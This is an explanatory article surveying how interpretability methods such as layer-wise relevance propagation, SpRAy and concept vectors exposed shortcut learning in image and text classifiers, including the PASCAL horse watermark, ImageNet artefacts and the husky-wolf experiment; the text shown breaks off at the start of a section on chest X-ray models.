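# Cases where looking inside a model exposed shortcut learning and led to a fix

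## Shortcuts, ways of looking inside a model, and what counts as a documented case

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model reaches the right answer on the wrong grounds. The model learns from examples labelled with the correct answer, and these usually contain cues that correlate with the label but do not define it. For example, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a classifier that detects grass will identify most cows correctly but fail on a cow on a beach. Grass is a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but fails to when the circumstances of data collection change. Research groups in Berlin call such right answers Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

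People can look for shortcuts by testing a model on data where the cue no longer matches the label, or by examining what the model computes, as interpretability researchers do. Examining the computation takes specialist labour and access to the model, so its value depends on how often it finds faults that testing would have missed and how much the model improves afterwards.

Most of the models in these cases are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function, most often the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training computes how the error would change with each weight (the gradient) and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

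### Why training finds the shortcut

The standard recipe, empirical risk minimisation, picks the weights θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Here x is the input, y is the label, and ℓ is a penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers. The formula does not distinguish an object from its background. Every example has equal weight, so a rule that works for 98% of images removes nearly all of the error.

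*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the training pictures equally well. Nothing in the data singles out shape as the intended rule, and adding more pictures with the same layout would not change that.

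Ambiguity is one reason networks learn shortcuts, but they also learn them when the true feature predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut is wrong one time in ten. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces this to the loss function. Its artificial data have a stable input that always equals the label (+1 or −1), a shortcut input that agrees with the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large, and 298 inputs of pure noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy but stayed below 40% on test data that reversed the correlation between the shortcut and the label.

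The model learns the shortcut because of how training increases the margin, which is the label times the model's output and is positive when the answer is right. The usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as margins grow. Where a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent finds weights that point in the same direction as the smallest weights giving every example a margin of at least 1. Keeping weights small favours large inputs, since a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut adds as much margin as a weight of 1 on the stable input. Relying on the shortcut leaves the roughly 100 exceptions on the wrong side, but the model can memorise them through the noise inputs with little extra weight. The trained model therefore uses the shortcut for 900 examples and memorises the rest, which doesn't help it on new data. Puli and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the exceptions are few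 enough, the shortcut large enough and the noise inputs numerous enough. They also proved that, in the same setting but with fewer inputs than examples, a linear model with equal margins on all examples uses only the stable input.

Cues are easier to learn when they are large or simple. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that achieves the best possible accuracy using that feature. In one of their datasets, each image stacks a handwritten digit on a photograph, with zero always paired with a car and one with a truck, so either half is enough to determine the label. Shuffling only the digits across the test images reduced the networks' ranking of the two classes to chance, while shuffling only the photographs left it perfect, so the networks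 had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks. On the synthetic data, the networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs fixed this.

Recent theory describes the race between the two features in time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for an idealised model: the shortcut gets ahead exactly when

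$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1)>\beta^{c}$$

where β^s and β^c are the signal strengths of the shortcut and the true feature, and α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. At α = 0.98 the factor in brackets is 0.96, so a shortcut only about 4% stronger than the true feature wins. At α = 0.5 the factor is zero and the shortcut gains nothing. When the condition holds, the loss on the exceptions goes up at the start of training while the loss on everything else goes down.

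LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a true feature that is harder to learn. The label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither is informative alone, while a third input usually matches the label. They proved that a two-layer network learns the third input first, exponentially fast, and that this then suppresses learning of the true feature. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the third input matches the label and to 0 on those where it doesn't. The proof applies only when the share of mismatched examples shrinks towards zero. For a fixed share, they have preliminary evidence of a milder outcome, in which the network keeps the shortcut but eventually learns the true feature too, in a separate set of units.

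How much work a repair takes depends a good deal on which of these outcomes a real network resembles. If the network has learned the true feature but gives it less weight than the shortcut, retraining the last layer may be enough. That wouldn't fix a network like those in the digit-and-car experiment, because it has no true feature to reweight.

### What an overall accuracy hides

Developers normally split their data at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. This internal test detects memorisation of the training images, because the test images are new, but it cannot detect a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same correlation in both parts.

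Take 1,000 images, half of class A and half of class B, with a stamp in the corner of most B images and few A images. A group is the set of examples that share one label and one state of the cue. Suppose a classifier answers "B" whenever it detects the stamp and "A" otherwise, and computes nothing else:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no stamp | 490 | 490 | 100% |
| A, stamp | 10 | 0 | 0% |
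| B, no stamp | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| B, stamp | 490 | 490 | 100% |

Overall accuracy is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. Average group accuracy, the mean of the four figures in the last column, is 50%, the same as random guessing. Worst-group accuracy is 0%. The internal test hides this fault, and developers also use it to choose between models, so they would pick this classifier over one that ignored the stamp and got 95% right in every group.

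Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built real datasets in these proportions. The simplest shows a small red square on a plain background. The brightness of the square determines the label, and the brightness of the background matches the label in 98% of images. They trained a standard image network on 800 images and kept the version with the best overall accuracy on 200 others. On those 200 it scored 97.5% overall, 49.7% in average group accuracy and 0.0% in the worst group. These figures are consistent with one mistake among the 196 images where the background matches the label and mistakes on all four where it doesn't. On a separate test set with equal groups, overall accuracy was 51.1%. The network had scored 100% in every group on the training images because it had memorised the 16 exceptions, much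 as the linear model of Puli and colleagues did, so even a breakdown by group on those images would not have revealed the problem.

Larger datasets show the same pattern in less extreme form. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) measured how standard training performs on three of them, now common test beds. Waterbirds pastes photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, and its 4,795 training images include only 56 waterbirds on land. CelebA contains celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the cue. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, where words such as "never" are associated with the label "contradiction".

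| Dataset | Overall test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Overall accuracy doesn't even rank models by how badly they fail. When Sagawa and colleagues repeated standard training on Waterbirds with a strong penalty on large weights, overall accuracy fell to 95.7% and accuracy on the worst group fell to 21.3%. When they stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, but a developer watching only overall accuracy would have seen a drop of 3.5 points, to 93.8%.

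A developer can compute group accuracies without looking inside the model, but only if someone has already identified the cue and labelled the images for it. A developer who doesn't suspect that the model relies on the stamp has no reason to label which images have one.

### Attribution: which parts of the input counted

An attribution method gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to one prediction. Drawn over an image, the scores form a heatmap. Write f(x) for the score that the network gives to a class. The gradient ∂f/∂x_i measures how fast that score would change with pixel i, and gradient-times-input multiplies it by the value the pixel actually has:

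$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model without a constant term, f = Σ w_i x_i, gradient-times-input gives each input the score w_i x_i, and the scores add up to the output. In the linear model of Puli and colleagues, the shortcut input has size B and weight w_z, and the stable input has size 1 and weight w_y. They proved that B·w_z exceeds w_y, so gradient-times-input would give the shortcut the larger score on every example.

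Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and hands the score back one layer at a time. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, state the rule as follows:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

R_j is the relevance of unit j in the later layer, and z_ij is what unit i contributed to it, typically the activation of i times the connecting weight. The rule divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit with relevance 6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores sum to the output, Σ R_i = f(x). Lapuschkin and colleagues contrast this with methods that use the gradient alone, which measure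 what would change the score rather than what produced it. LRP differs less from gradient-times-input. In a ReLU network without constant terms, the plain LRP rule gives the same scores as that method, though practitioners mostly use variants of the rule that suppress noise.

Class activation maps work at a coarser grain. Many image networks end with a stack of K feature maps A_k(u,v), each recording how strongly one feature responds at each position. The network averages every map over its Z positions and adds the averages up with class weights w_k. Exchanging the order of the two sums gives a map of the evidence:

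$$f=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad M(u,v)=\sum_k w_k\,A_k(u,v)$$

The mean of M over all positions is the class score. Grad-CAM, a widely used generalisation, also works on networks with different final layers. It replaces w_k with the average gradient of the score with respect to map k and keeps only the positive part of the resulting map. In a common network with an input of 224 by 224 pixels, the map is only 7 by 7, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide. A map this coarse can locate a corner of an X-ray but not a letter printed there.

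A heatmap covers only one image, which may not contain the shortcut cue. Delzer and Bender point out that a person could look through many sensible heatmaps before finding an odd one. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to automate the search. It computes a heatmap for every image, shrinks the heatmaps to one size, links each to those most similar to it, and clusters the resulting network. A person then views a few clusters instead of thousands of images. In an animal classifier, for example, one cluster may show relevance on the animal and another on a patch of the image's margin.

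### Probes, concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

Heatmaps work best for cues confined to one part of the image. A colour cast from one laboratory's stain covers the whole image, and so does the evidence of disease. For such cues, researchers examine the activations in the middle of the network. Here a is the list of activations at one layer, and q is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent.

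A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts q from a. A linear probe computes q̂ = σ(w·a + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on new examples, the layer carries information about the cue, but later layers may not use it. For example, a network may well encode the hospital of origin without its diagnosis depending on it.

A concept vector goes a step further with much the same material. It is the direction v in activation space that separates examples with the cue from examples without it, and the weights of a linear probe can serve as v. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is then

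$$S=\nabla_a f\cdot v$$

which measures how the score changes as the activations move towards "more cue". Delzer and Bender add a practical warning: all the examples should come from one class. Otherwise, since cue and label go together in the data, the direction mixes the two. They also describe a variant that copes better with noise, v = cov(a,q)/var(q), which for a yes-or-no cue is just the difference between the mean activations with and without it. The same vector allows a deletion. With v scaled to length 1 and z the mean activation of cue-free examples, the replacement

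$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a-z)$$

sets every example to the same value along the direction of the cue. The risk is that real evidence partly shares that direction, in which case the deletion removes some of it too.

Probes and concept vectors both require labels for the cue, hence a suspicion. Sparse autoencoders do not. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few active features out of many:

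$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_d h+b_d,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k |h_k|$$

The term in λ penalizes every active feature, so most entries of h are zero for any one input. h is typically many times longer than a, which leaves room for narrow features. People interpret a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and describing what these have in common. They can switch feature k off by setting h_k to zero and passing the reconstruction on to the next layer. The reconstruction is never exact, so some of the change in the output may come from reconstruction error rather than from switching off the feature.

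Attribution, heatmap clustering and sparse autoencoders can reveal a cue nobody had thought of, while probes and concept vectors mostly confirm or measure one that somebody already has in mind.

### Where inspection of internals ends

Inspecting a model's internals means reading its weights, activations or gradients, and some tools that draw heatmaps do none of these. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides an image into patches, blanks out random selections of them and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the output from which patches are visible, and each patch's coefficient becomes its score. The result looks like any other heatmap, but anyone who can query the model can make one, including a customer or a competitor, so a shortcut found with LIME is not evidence that access to the internals is valuable.

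External tests also don't count as looking inside a model. A team can test a finished chest X-ray model on scans from another hospital using only the scans, their labels and the model's outputs.

Other tools are harder to classify as inspection or testing. Counterfactual explainers alter an image as little as possible until the model changes its answer, and people then check whether the alteration touched the object or the shortcut cue. Many of them follow the model's own gradients, which counts as inspection. But the explainer that Delzer and Bender tested takes its gradients from a smoother copy trained to imitate the original, and making such a copy requires, in principle, only the original's answers. Under a strict definition of inspection, that tool's results would have to be classed as testing, or at least marked as doubtful.

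Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough to find shortcuts, because an input can vary in too many ways to try them all and real test sets are small and unrepresentative. Twenty cues that may each be present or absent do combine in more than a million ways, but a tester can catch one bad cue without trying every combination. Varying the right cue once is enough, and the difficulty is knowing which one to vary.

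### The five links of a complete case

A case is complete if people found the shortcut by looking inside the model, confirmed it by intervention, repaired the model, and measured the gain on data where the shortcut fails. It must also be unlikely that input-output testing would have found the fault with as little effort. Each requirement rules out one way of overstating what inspection achieved.

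A case counts only if inspecting the model revealed the shortcut. If researchers already knew that a dataset had a watermark problem, a heatmap of it only illustrates the problem. The heatmap looks the same either way, so we have to rely on the written account for the order of events.

A heatmap shows which regions of an image were relevant to a model's output, but not whether a particular cue in them changed the answer. Heat on the lower left corner of a photograph might come from a caption or from the grass behind it. To find out, researchers have to intervene by changing the cue, holding everything else fixed and checking the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted a source tag from horse photographs onto a picture of a Ferrari, and the model's answer changed from car to horse. Switching off an internal feature applies the same test inside the network.

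Someone still has to repair the model after the diagnosis, and the obvious repair may fail. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other entries, such as the names of women's colleges.

The gain has to be measured on data where the shortcut fails, because a good repair can lower the score on the ordinary test. Suppose the repaired stamp classifier gets 90% right in all four groups. Its worst-group accuracy has risen from 0% to 90%, but its score on the internal test has dropped from 98% to 90%. The groups must also be large enough to measure accuracy reliably. Delzer and Bender kept only two validation images in each minority group to imitate the scarcity of medical data, so one image moves that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average group accuracy by 12.5.

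The comparison with testing is the least firm requirement, because it concerns something that did not happen, but a case still has to include it. If one run on a second hospital's scans would have exposed the fault, inspection added little, even if it came first. It may still have helped by identifying the cue to blame, which a repair usually requires and a drop in performance on outside data does not reveal. The judgment depends on what data the developers had at the time. They could have run the test in an afternoon if they had scans from two sites, but not if all their images came from one archive.

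## Photograph classifiers: the horse watermark and the artefacts in ImageNet

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. A model has to decide which of 20 kinds of object each photograph contains. About a fifth of the horse pictures carry a copyright tag near the edge. The tag went unnoticed for almost a decade, until researchers drew heatmaps for a classifier that had learned to use it.

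### The copyright tag on the horses

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network, with a pretrained deep network that they fine-tuned for the task. The Fisher-vector classifier describes many small patches of a photograph by their local texture, compares each with a vocabulary of typical patches, averages the differences into one long list of numbers and passes the list to a linear classifier. The table gives average precision, which reaches 100% when every photograph with the object ranks above every photograph without it.

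| Class | Fisher vector | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Cow | 47.60% | 61.10% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

On these scores the two models were about equally good at horses, although the network was far ahead on sheep and cows.

To see what each model used, Bach and colleagues extended layer-wise relevance propagation to Fisher vectors. A linear classifier's score is a sum over the D entries of the Fisher vector φ, so the relevance of an entry is its own term in the sum plus an equal share of the constant b. Each entry is in turn an average over patches, so patch l gets a share in proportion to m_d(l), its contribution to entry d:

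$$R_d=w_d\,\phi_d+\frac{b}{D},\qquad R_l=\sum_d\frac{m_d(l)}{\sum_{l'}m_d(l')}\,R_d$$

The last step spreads the relevance of each patch evenly over its pixels. The researchers added a constant to the denominator because contributions of opposite sign can nearly cancel, leaving it close to zero. To test whether the heatmaps showed which regions mattered to the classifier, they scrambled the image region by region. The score fell faster when they started with the most relevant regions than when they scrambled regions in random order.

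For a horse photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse. The Fisher-vector heatmap put almost all its relevance in the bottom-left corner, where the photograph had a copyright tag. The average heatmap over a sample of horse pictures highlighted the same corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues later reported that cutting out the tag stopped the Fisher-vector model from classifying the picture as a horse but hardly changed the network's output. Pasting the tag onto the Ferrari made the Fisher-vector model classify it as a horse.

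The tag cannot explain the whole score, though. A model that recognised only the tagged fifth of the horses and ranked the rest at random would score far below an average precision of 80%. The Fisher-vector model must have used other cues, some valid and some spurious, to find most of the horses.

Bach and colleagues attributed the network's lack of reliance on the tag to its depth and its training on many classes at once. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either, because the Fisher-vector classifier was trained on photographs from the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC and the network on photographs from the 2012 edition. If the later edition has fewer tagged horses, the tag would have been less useful to the network during training.

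They also measured how much the models relied on an object's surroundings in general. PASCAL VOC comes with a box drawn around each object, so they divided the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it. The Fisher-vector model had its highest ratios for boats and aeroplanes, where it used water and sky. Whether that is a fault depends on the application. A harbour camera can safely use water to find boats, but a horse detector should not depend on a photographer's copyright notice in any sensible application.

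Bach and colleagues recommended choosing another model or extending the dataset so that the tag no longer helps. Neither paper's main text reports retraining the Fisher-vector classifier. The horse watermark is therefore a well-confirmed shortcut with no reported fix or measured gain, even though a better model was already available and switching to it would have been easy.

### How SpRAy sorts thousands of heatmaps

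One odd heatmap led to the tag. SpRAy automates that kind of search by clustering the heatmaps of one class at a time. Its links between similar heatmaps form a graph, which a matrix A records: A_ij is the similarity of heatmaps i and j, or zero if there is no link. With D as the diagonal matrix of row sums of A, the next step computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph's normalised Laplacian,

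$$L=I-D^{-1/2}A\,D^{-1/2}$$

The eigenvalues indicate how many groups there are. If the graph falls into k pieces with no links between them, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. If a few weak links connect the pieces, k eigenvalues are close to zero and the next one is clearly larger. This jump is called the eigengap, and a large one suggests that the model has several distinct ways of recognising the class. The i-th entries of the first q eigenvectors are the coordinates of image i in a q-dimensional space, the spectral embedding, where images with similar heatmaps lie close together. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each image to a group, and another algorithm draws the groups as a two-dimensional map.

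In the last step, a person looks at photographs and heatmaps from each cluster and decides whether the model is using the object or something else. The mathematics only separates the groups. It includes no information about what a horse is, so it can't show that a cluster of copyright tags reflects a shortcut and a cluster of side views doesn't.

SpRAy grouped the Fisher-vector model's horse heatmaps into four clusters. In one, the relevance was on a horse and its rider, and in another it was on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it was on the copyright tag, with portrait photographs in one cluster and landscape photographs in the other.

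Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag by then, so this result served as a check on the method. They made a new discovery in the aeroplane class. The deep network, which had looked much sounder than its rival on horses, accepts only square images, so the software pads other shapes at the borders. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they went through heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand, and noticed it only because of the large eigengaps for aeroplanes. Changing how the software padded the images strongly affected the network's output.

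### From 20 classes to 1,000

ImageNet, the dataset on which developers pretrain many vision models, has 1,000 classes and more than a million images in its usual version. Nobody wants to compare 1,000 lists of eigenvalues by eye. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, a preprint that reached a journal in 2022, therefore added a score that ranks the classes. For a given clustering, Fisher discriminant analysis compares the distance between cluster centres with the spread within clusters, and returns a separability R. The class score is the mean over a set of different clusterings 𝒦:

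$$\tau=\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{C\in\mathcal K}R(C)$$

A class with a high τ has at least one group of images whose heatmaps stand well apart from the rest.

They applied this to VGG-16, a widely used pretrained network, and inspected 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, τ was good at ranking classes with artefacts above those without. In the other two sets it did no better than chance, and a few of the lowest-scoring classes had artefacts too, so a high score is a good reason to inspect a class but a low score doesn't rule out artefacts.

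They mostly found artefacts in images taken from the web. Pictures of garbage trucks shared a watermark in the bottom-left corner. Pictures of cartons had Chinese characters across the middle and a second watermark, in Latin letters, that also appears in many other classes. The laptop class, which had a strikingly high score, contained many nearly identical computer-drawn lids with different patterns printed on them. Many pictures of mountain bikes had a grey border. Stoles, a kind of shawl, often hung on mannequins, and the network used the mannequin's head as a cue.

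Some artefacts showed up only when the researchers clustered relevance inside the network instead of on the pixels. For the swimming trunks class, the clusters separated best at the fourth layer. The two most distinct of the 32 clusters there contained valid pictures of trunks, and only the third showed the shortcut, which was relying on bare male torsos.

Anders and colleagues found that a simpler way of reading activations failed on this kind of problem. The method was designed to catch backdoors, triggers that an attacker plants in wrongly labelled training images, and it flags images whose activations are outliers within their class. When they put a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels on small photographs of other objects and labelled these "airplane", the method found the patched images perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. When they put the same patch on a quarter of the real aeroplanes, the AUC was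 0.50, no better than chance, because a patched aeroplane otherwise still looks like an aeroplane and its activations don't stand out.

SpRAy can also miss shortcuts. The researchers trained a separate network for each of the ten handwritten digits, colouring a fifth of that digit's examples each time. SpRAy clearly separated the coloured examples from the plain ones for six of the digits. It didn't for the digit 8, although the network often classified other digits as 8 when they had that colour.

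### Adding the artefact or projecting it out

Once SpRAy has sorted a class into images with the artefact and images without it, the two sets yield a concept vector v. Anders and colleagues proposed two repairs that use it, under the joint name Class Artifact Compensation. The additive repair changes the training data and the projective repair changes the network. Both use the formula for deleting a concept, but with different reference points:

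$$\text{additive: } a'=a-vv^{\top}(a-z^{+})\qquad\qquad \text{projective: } a'=a-vv^{\top}(a-z^{-})$$

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the mean activations of images with and without the artefact, respectively. Suppose the activation along v averages 6 with the watermark and 1 without it. The additive formula sets the activation to 6, as if the watermark were present, and the projective formula sets it to 1, as if the watermark were absent.

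The additive repair applies its formula to a random share of training images from all classes, then continues training the layers above. The watermark now turns up on trucks, dogs and teapots alike, so it no longer predicts the label and the network gains nothing by using it. For a watermark that is always in the same place, the researchers could skip the concept vector and paste the pixels themselves:

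$$x'=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,z$$

where z holds the pixels of the watermark and α is its opacity at each point, zero everywhere else.

The projective repair requires no further training. Its formula is added to the network as a permanent step, which for a linear layer directly above is equivalent to replacing the weights w with w − (w·v)v. This takes minutes rather than days, but Anders and colleagues concede that it will not make the model generalise better. The other weights do not change, so a network that relied on the watermark instead of learning about trucks has still learned little about trucks. Anders and colleagues value the repair because it gives a fairer estimate of how well the model performs without the artefact.

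### What the repairs changed

Anders and colleagues tested each model on the normal validation images and on copies with the artefact pasted onto every one. They used 100 of the ImageNet classes and fine-tuned for 10 epochs (passes through the training data). They also fine-tuned a control model in the same way on unaltered images, because extra training by itself changes a model.

On normal images, the additive repair caused no visible loss of accuracy for any artefact. On the altered images, the results of pasting in pixels varied a great deal:

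| Class and artefact | Repaired model against control, artefact on every image |
|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle: cutting pattern | Control collapsed; repaired model recovered to about 50% |
| Carton: Chinese characters | Clear gain |
| Stole: mannequin head | Slight gain |
| Garbage truck: watermark | Very slight gain at best |
| Carton: watermark in Latin letters | No visible gain |
| Stole: rounded picture edges | No visible gain |

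The last three artefacts in the table hardly hurt the control model either, so there was little to repair. One of them, the garbage-truck watermark, had looked like a textbook shortcut, with a tight cluster and heatmaps that strongly highlighted the letters. Anders and colleagues called the result somewhat surprising. One possible reason is that the watermark adds to the evidence for a truck but is too weak to outweigh a clearly visible dog. A developer who counted the watermarks highlighted in heatmaps would have overestimated the number of faults worth fixing.

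The largest gain, for the jigsaw puzzle class, is also the most debatable, because the outline of interlocking pieces is arguably what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle. Anders and colleagues note that in many images nothing else defines the class. When they repaired the network at its input layer, relevance in one picture moved from the pieces to a panda's head, which is hardly better evidence of a puzzle. The Chinese characters on the cartons are a clearer example of a shortcut, because they have nothing to do with cardboard. Removing the network's reliance on them made it measurably more robust, with no visible downside.

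The additive repair looked much stronger when the researchers worked with activations instead of pixels. For four artefacts (the jigsaw pattern, the mountain-bike border, the mannequin head and a coloured pattern on ocarinas), the repaired model did almost as well with the artefact on every image as without it, if they picked the right layer. Simple artefacts needed an early layer and complex ones a late layer. But the researchers simulated the artefact by adding the same v to the activations that they had used for the repair. If v points in a slightly wrong direction, the test has the same error and cannot detect it. Heatmaps suggested this happened with the ocarinas, where the repaired model still used part of the pattern.

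The problem is worse for the projective repair, which erases anything along v by construction. For stoles at the fourth layer, adding v to images of other classes cut the average score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 out of 1 and raised the score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. Projection brought them back to 0.87 and 0.11. The effect of adding v is evidence that v represents something the network associates with stoles. The recovery follows almost automatically from removing v, and Anders and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the repair works on real artefacts. Handwritten digits allowed a more independent test because the researchers could recolour the actual images, and the projected network performed better than the original. Projecting along a random direction instead made the network considerably worse.

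They also tried the projective repair on two datasets with known problems. In ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured plasters appear only beside benign moles, so a network could learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a mole is benign. Adding the plaster direction at the tenth layer cut the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11, and projection restored it to 0.96. These figures come from the training images and share the weakness just described, so they don't show how the network would diagnose a melanoma with a real plaster next to it.

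The other dataset, Adience, consists of face photographs with gender labels, and shirt collars are common among the men and rare among the women. The network was 94.02% accurate on held-out faces. Projection at the tenth layer corrected 8.4% of the men it had misclassified, but misclassified 0.4% of those it had classified correctly. For women the figures were 3.1% and 0.9%. Overall accuracy fell because the network had originally classified far more faces correctly than incorrectly. If the error rate among women was about 6%, as it was overall, the repair corrected roughly 0.2% of all the women and misclassified another 0.8%. Some loss is expected when a useful cue is removed. Anders and colleagues don't report accuracy on women with collars, which would show whether the model had become fairer. The vector also fit women poorly because it came only from pictures of men, and in one corrected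 photograph the supposed collar was a pearl necklace.

### The husky and the wolf

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) state that they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Writers on shortcut learning often cite this classifier as though the flaw had been discovered in a working system.

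The subjects of the experiment were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the model's predictions, eight of them correct. The model had misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, then saw the same images with LIME explanations and answered again.

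| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large for such a small group, but no comparison group looked at the same ten pictures a second time without explanations, so part of the change may come from thinking again. Nearly half the students had already suspected the snow after seeing only the ten images and the model's answers. Even a real discovery made with LIME would not count as looking inside the model.

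A less famous experiment in the same paper used explanations to improve a classifier. The classifier had learned to separate posts from an atheist and a Christian discussion group. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on a new collection of websites about the two subjects, because it relied on message headers and authors' names. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers with no training in machine learning LIME explanations for ten posts at a time and asked them to strike out words the classifier should not use. They then retrained the classifier without those words and repeated the process with new workers. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of a person's time in total, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the websites, which the workers had never seen. For comparison, a version that the researchers cleaned themselves scored 88.6% on posts and 69.0% on websites.

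So the gain appeared on unaltered outside data, which was not true of any of the ImageNet repairs. But the researchers knew about the headers and names before they began.

### Scores on the five links

| Case | Found by inspection | Confirmed by intervention | Repaired | Gain where the shortcut fails | Testing unlikely to find it as cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse tag | Yes | Yes | No | No | Doubtful |
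| Aeroplane padding | Yes | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Chinese characters on cartons | Yes | Yes | Yes | On pasted images only | Probably |
| Plasters beside moles | No | In activations only | Yes | No | No |
| Shirt collars | Unclear | In activations only | Yes | No | No |
| Husky and wolf | No, planted | No | No | No | No |
| Newsgroup headers and names | No, known before | By retraining | Yes | Yes | No |

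The last column is a matter of judgement. For the horse tag, the scores contained a hint, because the Fisher-vector model did 33 points better on horses than on cows, while the network did 20 points better. Testing on horse photographs from another source would also have been easy. But only a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, and accuracy tends to drop on any new source, so a tester could have explained the drop without suspecting a copyright notice.

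The aeroplane padding would have been harder to detect without looking inside the model, because the software pads new photographs in the same way as old ones. Varying the padding would have exposed the fault within minutes, but someone would first have had to suspect it, and these researchers had missed it even while looking at heatmaps.

The cartons come closest to a complete case. Testing the network on a photograph of a plain box from another source might have revealed that it was weak on cartons, but not why. With 1,000 classes, few testers would have thought to add Chinese characters to images of everything else. But the case doesn't show a gain on ordinary photographs. The repair helps when the characters appear on something that isn't a carton, and nobody measured how often that happens.

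## Hospital scans: metal markers, scanner traces and COVID-19 datasets

Anders and colleagues could show gains only on photographs they had altered themselves. Medical imaging allows a more natural test, because every hospital has its own scanners, staff and patients, and a model that relies on features specific to one hospital's scans should do worse on another's. In the two best-documented X-ray cases, the researchers ran that test before drawing heatmaps.

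### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a standard image network to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had images from three American hospital systems:

| Source | X-rays | Labelled with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
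| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

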